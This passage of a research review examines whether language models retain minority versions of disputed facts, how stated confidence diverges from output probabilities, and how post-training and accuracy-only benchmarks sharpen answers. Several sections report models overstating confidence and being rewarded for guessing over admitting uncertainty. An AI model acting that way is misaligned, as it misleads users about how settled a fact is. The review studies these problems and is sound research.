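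The researchers measure knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer ranks higher. The probe outperformed every score based on output probabilities, for all three models and all four types of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers call this gap "hidden knowledge".

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked to judge the candidates, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% chance of being correct, whereas the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

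Here, too, the researchers supplied the missing answer, so the 9% needs a baseline. They could add a wrong but believable name that the model had never sampled and count how often the probe ranked it first. There is no obvious reason to expect a high rate, because the probe's positive training examples were correct answers that the model gave readily, so the probe had little chance to learn to favour rare ones. With 50 wrong candidates on the list, a randomly ranked name would come first about 2% of the time.

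The larger difficulty is that the probe is designed to identify correct answers, not versions that appeared in the training text. If B is the true height and most documents wrongly say A, the probe might find B. But if B is a common error, a good probe should rank it low, no matter how firmly the model has stored it. Finding false minority versions would take a probe trained to distinguish statements that appeared in the training text from equally plausible ones that didn't, and training it would require knowing what was in the corpus.

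### How rare a version can be

None of these retrieval experiments varied the share of the corpus that states a given version, so they don't establish the share below which B becomes indistinguishable from C. Zhao and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both suspect that recent answers lose to older ones because fewer documents state them, but neither group counted the documents. Davidson and colleagues varied how long their models trained on a fact, but didn't train them on competing versions of it.

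Frequency matching implies a rough lower limit on how common a version must be to be retrieved. Suppose a model assigns 1% of its probability to heights that nobody wrote, spread evenly over 100 of them. Each gets 0.01%, so a version stated in one document out of 10,000 would be no more probable than an invented one. Sharpening lowers the probability of every minority version, which makes B harder to sample. But if it affects B and C in the same way, B still ranks above C, and a method that compares the two could still find B.

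The number of documents probably matters as much as the share. If 100,000 documents give a height, a 1% share means 1,000 statements of B, which may be plenty to learn from. If only 200 documents give one, the same share means two statements, and the model may never learn B. The limit should also depend on the retrieval method, since Davidson and colleagues found that models need less exposure to recognize an answer than to produce it.

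To measure the limit, researchers could plant B at shares from 30% down to a fraction of 1%, leave C out of the corpus, and repeat the experiment with different numbers of documents. They would also need to save copies of the model throughout training. Without those copies, if B did no better than C at the end, they couldn't tell whether B had been too rare to learn or the model had learned it and then lost it.

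## Stated confidence, and what later training does to it

Most users never see a model's probabilities, and few ask the same question enough times to see how the answers vary. They learn that a fact is disputed only if the answer's wording suggests it or if they ask the model how sure it is. A model that has learned both heights for the mountain could write "A, though some sources give B", "A, and I'm 70% sure", or just "A".

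### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers usually elicit confidence by asking the model a second question about its answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used three versions:

- **Percentage.** The model gives the chance that the answer is correct, from 0% to 100%.
- **Phrase.** The model picks one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.
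- **P(True).** The researchers ask whether the answer is correct and read off the probability of the word "true".

The first two are verbalized confidence. P(True) is an output probability, but for a different question from the original. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a finer scale of ten phrases, from "No chance" (below 10%) to "Almost certain" (above 90%). When a model hedges without being asked, a second model can rate the wording. With one prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the rating model scores a sentence from 0 to 100 based only on its tone.

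Researchers often score these figures with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 answers and gets 60 right, and assigns 70% to another 100 and gets 70 right, the gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

Stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still be useless for spotting disputed facts. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence is the same for a settled height as for a disputed one. A ranking score, which measures how often correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, would be 0.5 for this model, the same as chance.

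Both scores compare stated confidence with the truth. Researchers have to compare stated confidence with the output probabilities to find out whether it reflects the model's split between versions. If a model gives answer A a probability of 70% but states 95% confidence in it, the gap is 25 percentage points, even if A is correct.

### Why the stated figure departs from the output probability

When a model writes "I am 95% sure", it generates the number like any other text, so the number depends on what the model has read. The training text has many examples of people expressing certainty, but it doesn't contain the model's own probabilities. It also rarely shows how widely a claim is shared, since a document that gives a mountain's height will hardly ever include the percentage of other documents that agree. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models overstate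 their confidence partly because they imitate how people express it.

Models also use expressions of confidence differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values that people attach to 115 phrases. "Toss-up" was 0.50 and "definite" was 0.99. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases and converted the phrases back into numbers. These numbers predicted which answers were correct better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. The models often wrote "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using that word, so a reader can also infer too much doubt from a hedge.

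*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports a worse result for four families of open models, which stated higher confidence in made-up answers than in correct ones, with ranking scores between 0.28 and 0.36. If that test had included disputed facts, moderate stated confidence on them might have meant only that the model had learned something about the subject.

A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models every option of each multiple-choice question, right or wrong, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers, by 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Because the answers were the same in both conditions, their quality can't explain the difference. Presenting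 a model's answer as the user's before asking about it reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

### How post-training can turn a 70/30 split into one answer

In post-training, developers often train the model first on example conversations and then with rewards. In one common method, people choose between pairs of replies, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In other cases, an automatic check rewards correct answers.

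Rewards have a different optimum from next-word training. Suppose post-training covers many disputed facts with a 70/30 split, the grader accepts the majority version in 70% of them and the minority version in the rest, and the model can't tell which are which. A model that gives the majority version with probability p earns an average reward of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The expected score rises with p, the probability that the model gives the majority version, and is highest at p = 1. It is 0.58 if the model matches the frequencies and 0.70 if it always gives the majority version, but cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.7.

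Developers usually limit the change by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. In the standard form of this penalty, the best odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in average reward between the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Here d is 0.4, so a β of 0.4 turns 70/30 into about 86/14, and a β of 0.1 turns it into about 99/1. The same reward can therefore produce moderate sharpening or majority collapse, depending on β.

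*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration after this kind of training to "preference collapse", in which a model optimized for people's preferences neglects alternative answers that might also be correct. Training rewards whatever the graders accept, so the answer the model favors is not necessarily the majority one. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models repeat from their training text.

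Rewards can also raise stated confidence without changing the split. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often prefer confident replies, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained on such rewards could keep its 70/30 split between the heights and still learn to write "I'm 95% sure".

### Tests that give no credit for doubt

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models adds to the problem. Their argument has four steps:

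1. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
2. Under this rule, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If A has a 70% chance of being right, answering A is worth 0.7 points on average. Even a blind guess among 1,000 heights is worth 0.001.
3. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.
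4. Developers work to raise these scores, so guessing survives post-training.

To support the first step, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale, and they suspect that this grader would often rate an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up facts. The second step is a simple proof that holds whatever the model has learned. The fourth step is the least certain because it depends on how much developers care about these scores.

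The argument explains why a model would answer rather than abstain, but not why it would overstate its confidence. A test that scores only the answer would give "A, but I'm only 70% sure" the same point as "A, definitely". The preference for confident replies better explains the tone. However, a reply that gives both heights without choosing one may well score zero, even when it describes the evidence best.

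As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so answering A at 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the model should answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three), so the expected score falls to −0.2 and the model should abstain. A developer could test whether the model acts on a 70% chance by comparing its choices at different thresholds, without asking it for a number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since argued against accuracy-based testing in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

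### Base models and assistants compared

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early comparison in two calibration plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with six newer pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and tested the post-trained models both with and without the usual chat format. Their results give these average calibration errors:

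| How confidence was measured | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Post-training made calibration worse on every measure, even though it raised accuracy by about four points. Most of the decline in calibration remained without the chat format, so the format isn't the main cause.

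The stated figures look especially bad partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so only a quarter of the answers were correct. A model whose stated confidence was 86% for every option would have an error of 0.61, the same as the average in the last row. Letter probabilities can't all be this high because they have to add up to one. But a model that gives high confidence to whichever answer it is shown would also be unhelpful about the mountain, since it could give 86% to both A and B.

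The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the base model trained further on example conversations, and that second version trained again on pairs of preferred and rejected replies using direct preference optimization (DPO). Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Their explanation is that the first two were trained to minimize cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities, and DPO doesn't do this. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared. Training on example conversations can still remove a dispute, because if the conversations always give the mountain's height as A, a model that matches them perfectly will also always give A.

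Some disagreement may survive as different answers to different wordings of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. A chat model that has learned two heights could therefore almost always answer A to one wording and B to another. Sampling only one wording would make the model look settled on a single height.

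None of these comparisons used facts chosen because training documents conflict on them. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover collections of common misconceptions, such as the TruthfulQA benchmark, because such questions aren't typical of the training text. The same reasoning applies to a disputed height where most documents are wrong, so good calibration on trivia doesn't guarantee it there. The two OpenAI models asked about Mount Bartle Frere, one at 75% and the later one at 99%, fit the general pattern, but they probably differ in much more than post-training.

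### Confidence on contested health claims

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, come closer to testing disputed facts. They wrote 12 health claims, four of each kind:

- **Clearly false**, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism.
- **Overstated**, such as that a ketogenic diet makes counting calories largely obsolete.
- **Absolutist**, meaning broadly defensible but too sweeping, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit beyond that of 7,500.

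Four chat models rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. Each model then faced a counter-claim it had written. The counter-claim was attributed to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and backed by one of four levels of evidence. The main measure was how far the rating moved towards the counter-claim, divided by the combined strength of the source and evidence.

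| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All four models moved least on the clearly false claims, but this doesn't show that they were less settled where the training text contained more disagreement. The claims were categorized by scientific standing, and nobody counted the documents on each side. Some of the "clearly false" claims may be among the most disputed in the corpus, because the web contains plenty of pages asserting that vaccines cause autism or that genetically modified food damages DNA.

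For Qwen and Llama, Qi and Lerman also measured how widely the output probabilities spread over the seven ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any counter-claim, Qwen's spread was about 0.36 on most false claims but 0.68 and 0.65 on two absolutist ones, about blue-light glasses and ice baths. Llama's spread was near zero on both the ice-bath claim and the false claim about genetically modified food. So the spread distinguished some of the contested claims in Qwen, but it did not distinguish the ice-bath claim in Llama.

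They then subtracted the model's internal certainty, defined as one minus this spread, from its stated confidence. Larger gaps went with larger shifts in Qwen's ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. There was no clear relationship in Llama.

The gap may be overstated for Qwen. Qi and Lerman treat 0.36 as a floor that the model can't go below even when it is fully committed, so a fully committed Qwen that said it was 95% sure would seem overconfident by 0.31. An even split between two of seven ratings also gives 0.36, and "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" begin with the same token. Qi and Lerman describe a step that should separate the two, but a floor at that value could mean that the step didn't always work.

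The study doesn't report average stated confidence for each kind of claim, and it includes no claims about things the models couldn't know. It therefore can't show whether the models stated less confidence about contested claims than about settled or unknown ones.

### Stated grades of evidence

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), a much larger study, asked 22 open models directly how well supported each of 3,093 medical claims was. The evidence for each claim had been graded high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model stated the right grade 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. A probe on the activations was right 47% of the time.

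The contrast is less striking than it looks, because 1,501 claims in the test set were graded "low", and a program that always gave that answer would have been right 49% of the time. The probe did pick up real information, since its ranking score for telling the grades apart was typically 0.72. But Tayebi Arasteh found that the signal was mostly in the wording of the claims and didn't transfer to other medical topics or grading systems.

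The stated grades were also hard to get right. Most of the labels ranked clinical trials by risk of bias relative to others in the same database, which a model can hardly judge from a one-sentence finding. Weak evidence also differs from disagreement, because there may be nothing in the corpus that contradicts a single small trial.

Chatbots can also sound certain on topics where false claims are common. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions about subjects such as vaccines and nutrition. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, apparently about the same audit, adds that the answers consistently sounded confident and that the chatbots refused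 only two of 250 prompts. Without similar questions on settled topics, we can't tell whether public disagreement lowered the chatbots' confidence.

### Hedging about the topic or about the answer

A model may write "sources differ" because its own answers vary, for example with 70% of its probability on A and 30% on B. Or it may do so because the question resembles others that people write about cautiously, in which case it might hedge even if it had only ever learned one answer.

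Famous disputes encourage models to state uncertainty because the training text describes the dispute itself. Many articles about intermittent fasting say that experts disagree, so a model can learn that sentence like any other fact. When an obscure mountain has two reported heights, each document usually gives only one. A model could therefore say "experts disagree" about fasting and give the mountain's height with full confidence, even if its probabilities were more evenly split over the mountain's height than over fasting.

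*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated audit that counts hedging words and disclaimers on controversial and settled subjects, and searches for controversial claims that a model states without hedging. Counting hedges by topic is a good way to find missing ones, but it doesn't establish why the others appear. On a controversial subject, the topic may sound contentious and the model's answers may also vary, and either could cause the model to hedge.

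A better test would vary the two separately with invented facts. Researchers could plant death tolls for invented massacres, which sound contentious, and lengths for invented bridges, which don't. For half of each, every document would give the same figure, and for the other half the documents would split 70/30. The two explanations predict different results:

| Planted fact | If the topic causes hedging | If the model's own split causes it |
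|---|---|---|
| Death toll, documents agree | Hedges | No hedge |
| Death toll, documents split | Hedges | Hedges |
| Bridge length, documents agree | No hedge | No hedge |
| Bridge length, documents split | No hedge | Hedges |

The first and last rows distinguish between them. The planted documents must not contain words such as "reportedly" or mention that other figures exist, or the model could copy the hedge. The researchers would also have to check the output probabilities after post-training. If post-training had turned a 70/30 split into 99/1, a confident answer about the bridge would accurately reflect the new probabilities. Adding questions about facts that no document states would show whether the model hedges differently when it has no information.

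No published study seems to have run this test. The medical study offers a little indirect support for the topic explanation, since the information about evidence strength that a probe found inside the models came largely from wording. However, the models' own stated grades didn't follow even the wording.

### Training a model to report its own split

Developers can train stated confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuned models stated probabilities that tracked their accuracy well. VOCAL, a method from Duan and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and instead assigns each phrase the number that best predicts whether answers containing it are correct, so "likely" might count as 0.9 from one model and 0.6 from another.

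Both approaches train stated confidence to track the truth rather than the model's output distribution. A model trained this way might correctly report 97% confidence in the majority height, but the user still wouldn't learn that three in ten documents give a different height.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict, from a mathematics problem alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. They scored each add-on on how well its predictions matched the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Models that could learn this easily also tended to be well calibrated. The add-on gives probabilities rather than a statement in words, but the result suggests that a model can sometimes learn to predict the spread of its answers before answering. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their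 Uncertainty* (2025) pursues the related goal of getting models to state that spread faithfully.

Which distribution a model is trained to report matters as much as the training itself. If post-training has pushed A from 70% to 99%, a model that reports its own probabilities will say 99%, and its answer won't reflect the disagreement in the corpus. The base model's distribution would be a better target. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method that already uses base models to recalibrate post-trained ones, although it also aims to make confidence match accuracy. There appears to be no published test of any of these methods on facts with conflicting training text. The closest result is from the coin experiment described earlier, where chat models gave some information about a learned bias but were poor at quantifying it.

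### When the conflicting documents are in the prompt

Researchers have tested more thoroughly how models respond to contradictions in documents they are given. This is a different ability, because the model only has to detect a conflict in its input, whereas to report disagreement in its training text it has to recover both versions from its weights.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o science questions with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident it was. One kind, mixed evidence, combined the correct passage with contradictions of half its sentences.

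| Evidence in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 73% |
| Correct passage | 0.99 | 92% |
| Mixed evidence | 0.98 | 91% |
| Contradictory passage only | 0.88 | 68% |

Adding contradictions to the correct passage hardly changed the model's confidence or its accuracy, so its high confidence was partly justified. But a user who saw only "98%" wouldn't have known that the evidence conflicted.

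*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) looked at the wording of longer answers. Its method splits an answer into claims and counts those that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A claim that acknowledges both sides counts as supported by both, so an answer that reports the disagreement properly scores zero. On 100 contentious questions, some documents supported and others contradicted 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims, 53% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Prompts asking for balanced answers raised or lowered these figures by no more than two percentage points.

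The prompt contained both sides of each question, so these models' one-sided claims can't be due to a missing minority answer. Even a model that had stored both heights for the mountain, and could retrieve them, might tell the user only one.
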